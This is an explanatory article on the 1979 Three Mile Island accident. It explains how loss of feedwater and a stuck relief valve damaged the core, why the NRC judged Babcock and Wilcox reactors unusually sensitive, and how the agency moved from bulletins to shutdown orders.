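# The 1979 shutdown of Babcock and Wilcox reactors after Three Mile Island

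## What went wrong at Three Mile Island, and how does such a reactor lose its cooling?

On 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks this as the most serious accident in the operating history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Babcock and Wilcox, an American engineering company, had designed and supplied the reactor. In April and May, the Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, had the company's operating reactors shut down until the utilities that owned them changed equipment, procedures and operator training.

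A utility that holds an NRC licence to operate a reactor is a licensee and answers to the agency for running the plant safely. The licensee at Three Mile Island was Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed). Babcock and Wilcox supplied the reactor and its steam system, and shared the job of training the operators with Met Ed. The NRC counted 70 nuclear power plants with operating licences in early 1979, and most had reactors from other makers.

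### How a pressurized water reactor stays cool

Three Mile Island had two pressurized water reactors, Unit 1 and Unit 2, and the accident happened in Unit 2. This type of reactor uses two separate bodies of water for cooling. Pumps circulate the first in a closed loop through the core, where the fuel heats it, and then through the steam generators. High pressure keeps this water liquid at around 600 degrees Fahrenheit (315°C), far above its normal boiling point.

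A steam generator is a heat exchanger. Hot reactor water flows through its many tubes and boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, outside them. The steam drives a turbine, condenses back to water and returns to the steam generator. Feedwater therefore both makes the steam that generates electricity and carries heat away from the reactor. If the feedwater pumps stop, the water left in the steam generators boils away. Engineers call this dryout, and once it happens the steam generators remove almost no heat.

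A reactor still needs cooling after the nuclear reaction stops. In a reactor trip, the rapid automatic shutdown, control rods drop into the core and fission almost stops within a second, but the radioactive material that fission has left in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. The President's Commission's report, *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, put this decay heat at 6 percent of the heat of fission. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text, a Babcock and Wilcox plant produces about 850 megawatts of electricity. It produces roughly three times as much heat, so 6 percent is about 150 megawatts. Decay heat falls with time, but it is more than enough to damage the fuel if nothing carries it away.

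Each plant therefore has a backup supply, called auxiliary feedwater (emergency feedwater in Babcock and Wilcox's terms), with its own pumps and storage tank. The water boils in the steam generators as usual, and the operators send the steam to the condenser or, if that is unavailable, into the open air. Once the reactor has tripped, the loop can work without its main pumps, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. This natural circulation moves enough heat to the steam generators, provided that pockets of steam do not interrupt the flow.

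The other half of the system controls pressure. Water expands as it warms, and a closed loop full of liquid has no room for the extra volume. The loop is therefore connected to a tank called the pressurizer, which holds water in its lower part and a cushion of steam above. When the reactor water warms, some of it flows into the tank and compresses the steam, which raises the pressure. A spray of cooler water then condenses part of the steam. If the spray is not enough, the relief valve at the top opens and lets steam out to a drain tank, with safety valves as a last resort. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can shut a block valve in the same line.

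Operators also used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole loop contained. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel itself, because the vessel is always full in normal operation. As long as the pressurizer had enough water, they assumed that the core was under water too.

High-pressure injection replaces water lost through a leak. In a small-break accident, reactor water escapes slowly through a small opening and the pressure in the loop stays fairly high, so it takes high-pressure pumps to push more water in. These pumps start automatically and draw from a large tank of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the nuclear reaction from restarting.

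### The accident of 28 March 1979

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with Unit 2 at 97 percent power, its feedwater pumps began to stop. They probably stopped because water had leaked into the compressed-air lines that work the valves on the polishers, the machines that remove dissolved minerals from the feedwater, and the valves had closed. The President's Commission found that the same leak had occurred at least twice before at Unit 2 and that Met Ed had not fixed the problem.

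The turbine shut down within two seconds. Without feedwater, the reactor water grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure climbed about 100 pounds per square inch (psi) above normal, to 2,255 psi. At that pressure the relief valve opened, as it should. The pressure kept rising, and the reactor tripped eight seconds after the first pump stopped. So far this was an ordinary transient, a disturbance that takes a reactor out of steady operation.

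Auxiliary feedwater failed next. All three pumps started, and an operator noted that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines to the steam generators blocked the water. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the pumps. The Commission could not establish whether staff had left the valves closed after the test or had reopened them and someone later shut them by mistake. Two lights on the control panel indicated that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry about a minute and 45 seconds into the accident. At eight minutes, an operator found the closed valves and opened them.

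Meanwhile the relief valve had stuck open. It should have closed 13 seconds in, when the pressure had fallen back to 2,205 psi, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what the reactor's cooling system held, escaped through the valve and a drain line. Nobody in the control room knew that the loss of feedwater had turned into a small-break accident.

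About two minutes into the accident, when the pressure had fallen to 1,600 psi, high-pressure injection started automatically and pumped in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience to Met Ed if the operators had left the injection running. But about two and a half minutes after it started, they shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. According to the preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), sent out eight days after the accident, the second pump was also off at about ten and a half minutes, and injection resumed shortly afterwards. The crew ran it on and off for the next few hours.

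The operators cut back the flow of water into the reactor because the pressurizer level was rising, which they took to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. The level was rising for other reasons. At first they were pumping in water faster than the open valve let it out. Then the steam generators dried out, so the remaining water heated up and expanded. Between five and six minutes in, the pressure fell to about 1,350 psi, low enough for reactor water at 584°F to boil. Steam bubbles formed in the loop and pushed water into the pressurizer, and its level gauge went off the top of its scale while the reactor was losing water.

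Training had prepared the operators to make this mistake. They had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because without a cushion of steam the pressure is hard to control and the equipment may be damaged. Edward Frederick, who turned the pumps down, told the Commission he had believed that "we were soon going to have a solid system". The crew also opened the drain line to let more water out. The low pressure was evidence that they were wrong, but they had never seen it together with a high water level, either in the plant or on the simulator.

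The operators missed or misread other clues, and more than 100 alarms sounding within minutes added to the confusion. According to one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve meant that the valve was open, and the recorded readings reached 285°F. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, the pipe usually ran at close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. An automatic pump was already moving that water to a neighbouring building that was not sealed, where gas escaping from the water became the main source of the radioactivity released off the site.

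The core was damaged in the third hour. Soon after 5:00 a.m. the four main reactor pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. To protect the pumps, the operators stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. Natural circulation should have taken over, but steam in the loop blocked it. By 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the core. Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, which ended the leak, but nobody turned high-pressure injection back up for almost another hour. As much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water by 6:48, and later calculations put the hottest parts at 3,500 to 4,000°F (about 1,900 to 2,200°C). At such temperatures the zirconium alloy around the fuel reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, some of which exploded inside the containment building that afternoon.

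The NRC learned of the accident at 7:45 a.m., when its regional office opened; Met Ed's first call had reached an answering service. Steady cooling returned after 16 hours, when the operators got a main reactor pump running and water flowed through a steam generator again. The NRC later estimated that the roughly two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray.

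### One plant's accident, or a fault of the design?

The first official diagnosis, the NRC's bulletin of 5 April, listed six "potential human, design and mechanical failures": the closed auxiliary feedwater valves, the stuck relief valve, the misleading pressurizer level, the pumping of radioactive water out of containment, the on-and-off injection and the stopping of the main reactor pumps.

Several of these problems were specific to Unit 2. Met Ed's staff had closed the feedwater valves, and the company had left the polisher fault uncorrected and tolerated a leak that accustomed the crew to a hot drain pipe. These failures suggested that the remedy was to run the plant better. Other problems were less clearly limited to one site. The Commission partly blamed the operators' training, which Babcock and Wilcox had helped provide, for turning a minor event into a serious one. The steam generators,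 which had gone dry in under two minutes, were also Babcock and Wilcox's own once-through design.

The importance of the feedwater loss is debatable. The President's Commission concluded that the eight minutes without auxiliary feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, beyond adding to the confusion. That seems right about the damage to the core, which came from the reactor losing water for hours. But by the Commission's own account, the failure of the main feedwater supply raised the pressure, which opened the relief valve, and the drying out of the steam generators helped raise the pressurizer level, which led the operators to cut back injection. A reactor that reacted less sharply to a loss of feedwater would have given the operators more time and less confusing readings.

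The question was urgent because Unit 2 was one of nine licensed Babcock and Wilcox reactors. Its twin, Unit 1, had been shut for refuelling and was about to restart on the morning of the accident, but it stayed shut. That left seven others, each of roughly 850 megawatts.

| Reactor | State | Licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | South Carolina | Duke Power |
| Rancho Seco | California | Sacramento Municipal Utility District |
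| Crystal River 3 | Florida | Florida Power |
| Davis-Besse 1 | Ohio | Toledo Edison |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 | Arkansas | Arkansas Power and Light |

The NRC suspected a shared fault almost at once. On 1 April, four days after the accident, its *Bulletin 79-05* (1979) told licensees that parts of the event had "apparent generic applicability" to operating Babcock and Wilcox reactors. The agency used "generic" for a problem that belongs to a type of plant rather than a single one. The same bulletin acknowledged that the specific causes were still undetermined. Before it had finished investigating, the NRC had to decide whether the accident came from two closed valves and a badly prepared crew, or from the way these reactors responded when feedwater failed. In the first case, it could deal with Met Ed and ask everyone else to check their valves. In the second, seven more reactors had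 the same weakness, and any of them could lose its feedwater on any day.

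## Why were Babcock and Wilcox reactors judged riskier than other makers' reactors?

The NRC attributed much of the trouble to the reactors' design. In its shutdown orders of May 1979, it described Babcock and Wilcox reactors as "unusually sensitive" to disturbances that begin on the feedwater side of the plant, and attributed this to five design features. NRC staff had explained the engineering in a status report of 25 April, which the agency reprinted in January 1980 in NUREG-0645, its two-volume record of the shutdown.

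The five features were:

1. steam generators that hold little water;
2. no direct reactor trip when the feedwater system fails;
3. reliance on an automatic control system to regulate feedwater;
4. a relief valve that opens before the reactor trips;
5. steam generators that sit low in relation to the reactor.

These matter mainly when feedwater stops flowing, because they leave operators less time to restore cooling and more to deal with.

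### What the five features do

Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering, the other American makers of pressurized water reactors, used steam generators with U-shaped tubes standing in a deep pool of water. Only part of the water turns to steam on each pass, and the rest recirculates, so a large reserve always remains. Babcock and Wilcox used straight tubes, and the feedwater boils away completely in a single pass along them, so engineers call the design "once-through". It needs much less water. The NRC staff estimated that without feedwater these steam generators would boil dry in about half a minute at full power, or in one to two minutes if the reactor tripped. The other makers' steam generators took many minutes to boil dry.

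A Babcock and Wilcox reactor produces about 2,550 megawatts of heat at full power, or about 76,000 megajoules in half a minute. Boiling a kilogram of water at the pressure in a steam generator takes about 1.6 megajoules, so for the water to last half a minute at full power, the plant's two steam generators must hold a little under 50 tonnes. If that water had to absorb only the decay heat, about 150 megawatts, it would last more than eight minutes. But most of it is used up absorbing the heat that the reactor produces before the trip and the heat already stored in the fuel and the reactor water. At Three Mile Island, the water lasted about a minute and 45 seconds.

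An early reactor trip is valuable when there is so little water in reserve. Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering reactors could trip on a signal from the steam generators, such as a low water level. Babcock and Wilcox reactors had no such direct trip. They tripped only when the reactor pressure had risen far enough, which took eight seconds at Three Mile Island. At full power, about a quarter of a thirty-second water supply boils away in that time.

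The relief valve opened during the same delay. Babcock and Wilcox had set the reactor to trip at 2,355 psi, 100 psi above the valve's setting, so a serious loss of feedwater would normally open the valve first. The valve could stick open each time. An earlier trip would have cut off most of the heat and often have kept the pressure below the valve's setting.

The integrated control system was Babcock and Wilcox's automatic system for matching reactor power, feedwater and turbine output. Once-through steam generators need such a system because the flow of feedwater has to follow the rate of boiling closely. But the company had built it to ordinary plant standards ("control-grade") instead of the stricter ones for safety equipment. A fault in the system, or in the instruments that fed it signals, could cut off the main feedwater. At most of the plants the system also regulated the auxiliary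 feedwater, so one fault could interfere with both supplies. The staff attributed 10 to 15 percent of events to the control system itself.

An accident at Rancho Seco in California on 20 March 1978 had already shown the problem. A worker changing a light bulb in the control panel dropped it, and it short-circuited a power supply for the plant's instruments. False readings reached the control system, which cut the feedwater, and the reactor tripped on high pressure. Later, cold water entered the steam generators and cooled the reactor by nearly 300°F in about an hour. Rapid cooling strains the thick steel of the reactor vessel. It also shrinks the reactor water, so the pressurizer level drops and the operators may think there is a leak. A steam generator with little water in it reacts sharply to too much feedwater as well as too little. Overcooling was still a concern in the NRC's *Task II.E.5*,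 a later programme on the sensitivity of these reactors.

The height of the steam generators affects natural circulation. The force that drives the flow is roughly

**driving pressure = g × H × (density of the cool water − density of the hot water)**

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and H is the height of the middle of the cooling zone above the middle of the core. If H is halved, the driving pressure for a given temperature difference is halved too. The flow falls by less than that, because slower water leaves the core hotter and therefore lighter, and because friction drops steeply as the flow slows. Under ordinary conditions the flow varies with approximately the cube root of H, so half the height costs only about a fifth of the flow.

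Steam in the loop is a more serious problem because it can stop the flow of water altogether. In these reactors, the pipe carrying hot water away from the core rises to a high bend before it enters the top of the steam generator. Steam collects in the bend, and a weak driving force is less able to push water past it. This happened at Three Mile Island after the operators turned off the last main reactor pumps.

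In a footnote, the NRC made a partial exception for Davis-Besse in Ohio. It considered that plant less dependent on the integrated control system, because a separate system regulated its auxiliary feedwater, and better suited to natural circulation, because its steam generators stand higher than those at the other plants.

### The case for the design

Babcock and Wilcox's choices had practical advantages. In a once-through steam generator, the upper part of the tubes keeps heating the steam after all the water has boiled. This drier, hotter steam drives a turbine slightly more efficiently. Because the generator holds little water, it also responds quickly when the demand for electricity changes. It can also be safer if a steam pipe breaks, because there is less water to boil off, so the reactor cools less suddenly and less steam enters the containment building.

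The relief valve's low setting and the lack of a direct trip were also useful because, together with the control system, they let a reactor keep running through a disturbance, such as a sudden loss of demand from the grid. An unnecessary trip stops the plant from generating electricity and puts it through another cycle of cooling and heating.

After the accident, the company's managers argued that the equipment could have handled the loss of feedwater if the operators had left high-pressure injection running, and the President's Commission agreed with them on this.

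The design also assumed that auxiliary feedwater would arrive within about a minute. If it does, the steam generators recover and the reactor cools down normally, however little water they held at first. The dispute over the small reserve is therefore largely about how often the backup fails and how soon operators can fix it. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators had been dry for more than six minutes when an operator opened the closed auxiliary feedwater valves. In a plant whose steam generators take many minutes to boil dry, the same mistake, corrected just as quickly, might not have affected cooling.

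### How the staff estimated the risk

In the status report, the staff expressed the risk as a product of three quantities:

**accident rate = A × B × C**

A is the number of times a year that a reactor loses its feedwater. B is the probability that auxiliary feedwater then fails, and C is the probability that high-pressure injection fails as well. Injection comes last because it can cool the core even when the steam generators are dry. The pumps force cold water into the reactor, and the heat leaves as steam and hot water through the valves on the pressurizer. The core overheats only if injection fails too.

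The staff put A at about two per reactor-year, meaning two in each year that one reactor operates, but had no values for B and C. If each backup failed once in 100 attempts, a figure used here only for illustration, the accident rate would be 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per reactor-year, or one accident in 5,000 reactor-years. With seven reactors running, that would be one accident in about 700 years.

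The multiplication is valid only if B and C describe what happens under the conditions that caused the feedwater loss. A fault in the control system might both stop the main feedwater and disable the auxiliary supply. For such a fault B is close to 1, however reliable the auxiliary pumps are in tests. If the control system starts a fraction *s* of the losses, and every one of those faults also disables the backup, the formula becomes:

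**accident rate = A × [(1 − s) × B + s] × C**

Taking *s* as 12.5 percent, the middle of the staff's range, gives about 0.0027 accidents per reactor-year, more than 13 times the first result. The table shows this case and several others, all with A equal to 2.

| Illustrative assumption | Accidents per reactor-year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| Backups fail independently, each 1 time in 100 | 0.0002 | 5,000 reactor-years |
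| Control system starts 12.5% of losses; 1 in 10 of its faults also disables auxiliary feedwater | 0.00045 | 2,200 reactor-years |
| Every such control-system fault disables auxiliary feedwater | 0.0027 | 370 reactor-years |
| As in the row above, but injection fails 1 time in 10 | 0.027 | 37 reactor-years |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails in every loss of feedwater; injection fails 1 time in 100 | 0.02 | 50 reactor-years |

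At the rate in the third row, seven reactors would together have an accident about every 53 years. That rate is probably too high, since many control-system faults would leave the auxiliary feedwater working. But even if only one in ten control-system faults disabled it, the risk would more than double. Nobody knew the true proportion in April 1979, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed the control system only later.

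High-pressure injection raises a similar difficulty, because working pumps don't help if the operators turn them down, as they did at Three Mile Island. C therefore has to include the chance that operators stop the injection, and that chance is greatest in the kind of accident that requires injection.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which gives the NRC independent advice, reported that representatives of Électricité de France, the French state electricity company, had found that such connections could greatly change an estimate. Using the methods of the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, they would have put the probability of the Three Mile Island sequence at around 3 in 10 million. When they linked the events through operator errors, they found a probability as high as 6 in 1,000, some 20,000 times greater. The committee expected that independent estimates by several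 institutions would have differed considerably. It also noted that figures for the Rancho Seco event depended heavily on how the analyst treated the loss of power to the control system.

The staff's formula also omits the sequence of events in the 1979 accident. A relief valve that sticks open drains the reactor whether or not auxiliary feedwater works. For that sequence, the probability that the valve opens and fails to close should replace B. The President's Commission found that relief valves at Babcock and Wilcox plants had stuck open nine times before Three Mile Island. The company's reactors had by then run commercially for roughly 30 reactor-years, so a valve had stuck open about once every three or four reactor-years. Operators had caught the earlier failures in time. Even so, this rate was far more reliable than any figure available for B or C, and changing the pressure settings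 could make the fault less frequent.

Two of the formula's three terms were unknown, so it could not show that these reactors were dangerous. It did identify what someone would have to establish before calling them safe: that the auxiliary feedwater was reliable, that the control system could not disable it, and that operators would leave the injection on.

### The warnings of 1977 and 1978

In May 1979 the staff published NUREG-0560, which assessed feedwater disturbances in Babcock and Wilcox reactors, considering the plants' operating history as well as their design. The closest precedent to Three Mile Island occurred at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977, when the plant was new and running at only 9 percent power. A false signal interrupted the feedwater. The relief valve opened and stuck open, the pressure fell, and high-pressure injection started automatically. When the pressurizer level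 then rose, the operators shut off the injection. After about 20 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve.

The core suffered no damage. It was producing little heat at such low power, and the crew found the leak about two hours sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island would. But the operators had made the same mistake for the same reason. Their plant was the only one with higher steam generators and separate control of its auxiliary feedwater, so the event is good evidence of the danger from the relief valve and the operators' training, but no evidence about the other plants' control systems or low steam generators.

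Some Babcock and Wilcox engineers understood what had happened. Joseph Kelly, who had gone to Davis-Besse to investigate, suggested in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer instructions about when to stop injection. Bert Dunn, the manager responsible for analysing emergency cooling, took up the matter in February 1978 and warned colleagues that the same sequence at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Staff in another department worried that leaving the injection on would fill the system completely with water, and asked for that question to be settled first. It was still unsettled in March 1979, and the company had sent no new instructions to the plants.

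Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached similar conclusions by calculation. The TVA, a federal power company, had ordered Babcock and Wilcox reactors, and Michelson was also a consultant to the ACRS. His analysis, finished in January 1978, dealt with very small breaks. Unlike a large break, a very small one does not carry away enough heat with the escaping water, so the reactor still depends on its steam generators, and steam in the loop may interrupt the circulation between them and the core. Michelson also pointed out that the pressurizer could be full while the rest of the system was losing water, and that operators might stop the injection because the pressurizer was full.

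The Tennessee Valley Authority sent the analysis to Babcock and Wilcox in the spring of 1978. The company did not reply until early 1979, and the analysis did not lead it to warn operators. A member of the ACRS had also given an early draft to the NRC's staff. An internal NRC memorandum in January 1978 discussed how the pressurizer level could mislead operators, but the agency did not tell licensees. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been pressing for a closer look at events at Davis-Besse, took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

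Each of these people had identified part of the accident in advance, but no one in either organisation treated the information as urgent enough to send to a control room.

### Did the company fail to report a defect?

Investigators for the President's Commission obtained a set of Babcock and Wilcox memoranda by subpoena, some of which recommended keeping information from the NRC. Part 21 of the NRC's regulations required suppliers as well as licensees to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980) records the agency's investigation, in October and November 1979, into whether the company's Nuclear Power Generation Division had broken this rule.

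The memoranda concerned two gaps in the company's safety analyses. The gaps came to light in November 1978, when Toledo Edison, the licensee at Davis-Besse, asked to lower the steam generator water level maintained by the auxiliary feedwater controls from 10 feet to 3. Niranjan Shah, a senior engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, looked for the analysis supporting the existing level and found that the analysis filed with the NRC assumed 32 feet. The company had done only preliminary studies at 10 feet and had not reported them. Shah thought that 10 feet was safe. The model then in use predicted that the core would be slightly uncovered and the metal around the fuel would warm by less than 20 degrees, but Shah attributed this to the model's simplicity.

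The second gap was that the company's engineers could find no formal analysis of a small-break accident with the main reactor pumps running. Eric Swanson, a supervising engineer, wrote to a colleague that the results of such an analysis might be unfavourable, and that both Babcock and Wilcox and Toledo Edison were in a "risk" position. Another engineer, Robert Jones, asked for the analysis in a memorandum of 11 December. Jones later told the investigators that he had deliberately made the memorandum vague and negative to make sure the work was funded.

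Eight days later Lucius Cartin, a senior engineer, described both gaps in a memorandum and suggested telling neither the NRC nor Toledo Edison. He told the investigators that the NRC might have demanded the missing analyses at unreasonably short notice, and shut plants down or reduced their power if the company could not produce them. Telling Toledo Edison would have had the same effect, because licensees had stricter duties to report. Cartin said he had never meant to withhold anything important to safety. His colleagues gave much the same account, and several called the gaps a technicality. Two also believed Toledo Edison already knew that nobody had formally analysed the 10-foot level.

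At Babcock and Wilcox, an employee who suspected a hazard filed a "preliminary safety concern". A manager had to sign it, and technical staff then evaluated it, with no deadline. Employees filed about 20 a year before the accident, and about one in five led to a report to the NRC. In 1978 none of the engineers thought that either gap justified filing one, although the company later opened a file on the reactor pumps. Raymond Lukin, the service manager who received Cartin's memorandum, told the investigators that he would certainly file one if the same facts came up after Three Mile Island.

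The engineers had an obvious interest in describing the gaps as harmless, and the manager of the company's legal department would not approve written statements from Swanson or Cartin, who instead testified orally under oath. Still, the memoranda offer some support for their account. Shah had written in December 1978, well before anyone was investigating, that the 10-foot level was safe. Few people had checked, which is more troubling. Swanson, Cartin, Lukin and the manager of plant design, Edgar Womack, all said they had relied on assurances from Dunn, whose own warning about Davis-Besse had gone unanswered that year. Dunn considered it obvious that a small break was less severe with the pumps running than when the plant also lost outside power, which stopped the pumps at once.

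That comparison left out a third possibility, in which the pumps run for a while and then stop. Running pumps keep a mixture of steam and water moving through the core, which can cool it even as water escapes, but they also push more water out through the break. If they stop late, the remaining water settles and may no longer cover the fuel. This happened at Three Mile Island after 5:41 a.m. By July 1979, Babcock and Wilcox, Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering had all found by calculation that running the pumps could make matters worse in some small breaks, and the NRC told operators to stop them promptly whenever low pressure started the injection. The missing analysis had mattered for safety, though this danger was common to all three makers' reactors. When the investigators reported in January 1980, the NRC had not yet decided whether Babcock and Wilcox had broken the reporting rule.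 The company had meanwhile widened its own procedure to cover any matter with "safety implications".

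## How did the NRC move from written instructions to a shutdown?

For most of April 1979, the NRC relied on written instructions, which its inspection office sent to the licensees of Babcock and Wilcox reactors in bulletins on 1, 5 and 21 April. In a bulletin, the agency describes a problem, tells licensees what to check or change, and asks for a written reply. Meanwhile, the reactors keep running under unchanged licences. By 27 April the staff had decided that the bulletins were not enough, and the licensees had agreed to shut down their reactors.

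### Three bulletins in three weeks

The first bulletin, the NRC's *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), was mostly a request for reviews. Licensees had to look for similar events in their plants' histories, check the positions of important valves, and make sure operators would not override safety equipment without good reason.

Four days later the agency issued more specific instructions. Once high-pressure injection had started automatically, operators were to leave it on for at least 20 minutes and until the reactor water was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless the low-pressure emergency pumps had taken over. They were no longer to judge the amount of water in the reactor from the pressurizer level alone. These rules addressed the mistakes the crew at Three Mile Island had made, and the NRC then expected such rules to be enough. The Harvard Crimson reported that NRC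 spokesman Frank Ingram said on 11 April that the agency was not considering shutting down any nuclear plants.

In its bulletin of 21 April, the NRC instructed operators to make sure that the reactor water was below its boiling point, and would stay there, before relying on natural circulation, so that steam would not block the flow again. The agency noted that a fairly high water level in the steam generators helps this flow. It also had licensees change two pressure settings so that the reactor would normally trip before the relief valve opened.

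That last change dealt with the best-documented fault in the design. Babcock and Wilcox told a Senate subcommittee at the end of April that the relief valves had opened more than 150 times in about 38 reactor-years. Valves had stuck nine times before Three Mile Island, or roughly once in every 17 openings. By making the valves open less often, the NRC gave them fewer chances to stick without shutting down any reactors.

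The NRC was also writing instructions in the bulletins faster than anyone could finish the analysis behind them, though this became clear only later. On 21 April it still described forced flow from the main reactor pumps as the preferred way to cool the core after a transient, and crews would have followed that advice. In July, after the new calculations on small breaks, the agency largely reversed it.

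### From the operators to the design

On 2 April, the day after the first bulletin, NRC staff began a separate study of whether the reactor's design had contributed to the accident. Harold Denton, who directed the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licensed reactors, described the study's progress to the Senate subcommittee on 30 April. A member of the ACRS staff summarised the session in the NRC's *Highlight of 3rd Hearing on Three Mile Island Unit 2* (1979). Denton said that the staff had at first thought mainly about the operators, then learned through further study how many feedwater disturbances Babcock and Wilcox reactors had experienced. He had also been occupied with the damaged reactor.

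Gary Hart, the subcommittee's chairman, was not satisfied with the pace. In March the NRC had shut five other plants over doubts that they could withstand earthquakes. Hart said that this had taken five days, and asked why shutting the Babcock and Wilcox reactors had taken a month. Denton answered that the risks had taken longer to perceive.

The answer is plausible. The earthquake problem came from an error in calculating pipe stresses, and once the staff knew of it, the calculations no longer supported the licences. Nobody had found a comparable error in the Babcock and Wilcox plants. Their feedwater systems, steam generators and trip settings were as the NRC had approved them, so to object now, the staff had to conclude that it had approved something it should have questioned. But the staff already had the Davis-Besse event of 1977 and the Rancho Seco event of 1978 in its files, and could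 have seen the pattern sooner.

The staff met with Babcock and Wilcox and four of the utilities on 24 April. The next day it gave the five commissioners its status report, which stated that the staff lacked reasonable assurance that the reactors could go on operating safely as they were. NUREG-0645, the NRC's later record of the shutdown, attributes this finding to NUREG-0560, the staff's assessment of feedwater disturbances. But the wording is in the status report, and the staff did not publish NUREG-0560 until May, after the first reactors had shut down.

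The NRC's legal test for letting a plant run is "reasonable assurance", which means sufficient confidence that the plant will not put the public at undue risk. The agency must make this finding before it issues an operating licence. The staff therefore had to say only whether it still had that confidence in these reactors, without having to show that an accident was likely or even that the reactors were more dangerous than the rules allowed.

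The NRC had three reasons to doubt that written instructions were enough. Babcock and Wilcox reactors often lost their feedwater, the staff had no figures for how reliable the backups were, and the bulletins relied even more on operators to recognise the event and act correctly within minutes. Three Mile Island was recent evidence that a licensed crew might fail to do so.

This kind of test could in principle close any plant, because engineers never know everything about a reactor. The missing figures mattered here because they concerned the backups, which this design would need often.

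### Three options

The staff presented three options to the Commission: issue more bulletins, require changes by a deadline while the reactors kept running, or shut the reactors down until the changes were complete.

Issuing more bulletins would have been the quickest and cheapest course. No plant would have lost output, and the NRC could have added instructions as it learned more. But bulletins mainly change procedures and settings. They could not by themselves add a direct reactor trip on loss of feedwater, or prevent a fault in the integrated control system from disabling the auxiliary feedwater. By 25 April the staff had issued three bulletins and still lacked reasonable assurance of safety, and more bulletins would not have changed that.

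A deadline would have secured the engineering work and kept the electricity flowing, but the reactors would have run without the changes until the work was done. Four of the seven reactors were running in late April. The staff estimated two losses of feedwater per reactor-year, so the four together would have had one about every six or seven weeks. If the changes took a month, there was about an even chance that at least one of the four would lose its feedwater in that time. Such a loss would most probably have ended harmlessly, as nearly all the earlier ones had, but the staff could not say how likely that was.

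A shutdown would remove that risk at once and give the licensees a strong reason to work fast. It would also take several large plants off the grid with summer approaching. The staff listed another drawback, that the criteria for restarting would be hard to specify. The agency would be closing the plants because it was not confident enough, and nobody had defined how much confidence was enough or how a licensee could demonstrate it. A plant closed for a cracked pipe, by contrast, can reopen when the pipe is sound. Two of the three terms in the staff's formula were unknown, so the licensees had no target number to meet.

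The commissioners let the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had long criticised the NRC's safety reviews, make a brief statement at their meeting on 25 April. The group urged them to shut all the Babcock and Wilcox plants immediately until the accident was understood. This position was coherent, since the NRC was choosing remedies before it had finished analysing the accident. But the criterion set no limit on how long the shutdown would last. The President's Commission did not report until the end of October, and engineers were still working out what had happened inside the core years later.

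The staff listed five changes, labelled (a) to (e), and made restart depend on completing them. An inspector could check whether a licensee had finished this work, so the decision no longer rested on a judgment about confidence. A reactor could also restart without anyone having calculated how safe it had become.

### The agreement of 27 April

Over the next two days the staff negotiated with the licensees, who agreed by Friday 27 April to make the five changes and to keep their reactors shut, or shut them down, until the changes were made. An NRC message announcing the terms gave a timetable for the four running reactors. Rancho Seco and one of Duke Power's three Oconee units would stop on 28 April, a second Oconee unit on 12 May and the third on 19 May. The NRC's rough estimate for the work was about a month.

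The licensees had bargained a little. At the Senate hearing three days later, Hart asked what had convinced the staff to accept less than it had first wanted. Denton replied that the only change was that two Oconee units had not shut down immediately. John MacMillan, head of Babcock and Wilcox's nuclear division, told the senators that the company preferred this arrangement to a full forced shutdown, though he also believed the plants could have kept running without endangering the public.

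Babcock and Wilcox had started on some remedies of its own. Since 9 April it had been demonstrating the accident to operators on its simulator, six at a time, in day-long sessions. It expected to recommend design improvements within six weeks, including a more direct indication of whether the relief valve was open and an instrument to warn operators when the reactor water was close to boiling. MacMillan presented these as ways to improve plants that were already safe, but the NRC staff wanted its own list finished first.

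### The text of an order

In May the Commission made the agreement legally binding by issuing confirmatory orders, which require a licensee to do what it has already agreed to do. One example is the order of 7 May to the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, the licensee at Rancho Seco.

The Commission began with its finding that, because of the five design features, the plants relied more than other pressurized water reactors on auxiliary feedwater, the integrated control system and emergency injection to recover from expected events, such as a loss of normal feedwater or outside power. If this equipment malfunctioned, the operators had to do much of the work. The Commission then recounted the bulletins, the staff's review and a letter of 27 April in which the utility had promised to act. It did not accuse the utility of breaking any rule.

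The commands came next. The utility had to complete five actions:

- (a) make auxiliary feedwater faster and more reliable;
- (b) write procedures for controlling it without the integrated control system;
- (c) install a direct reactor trip;
- (d) analyse small breaks and instruct operators accordingly;
- (e) have a senior operator with simulator training on the accident in the control room.

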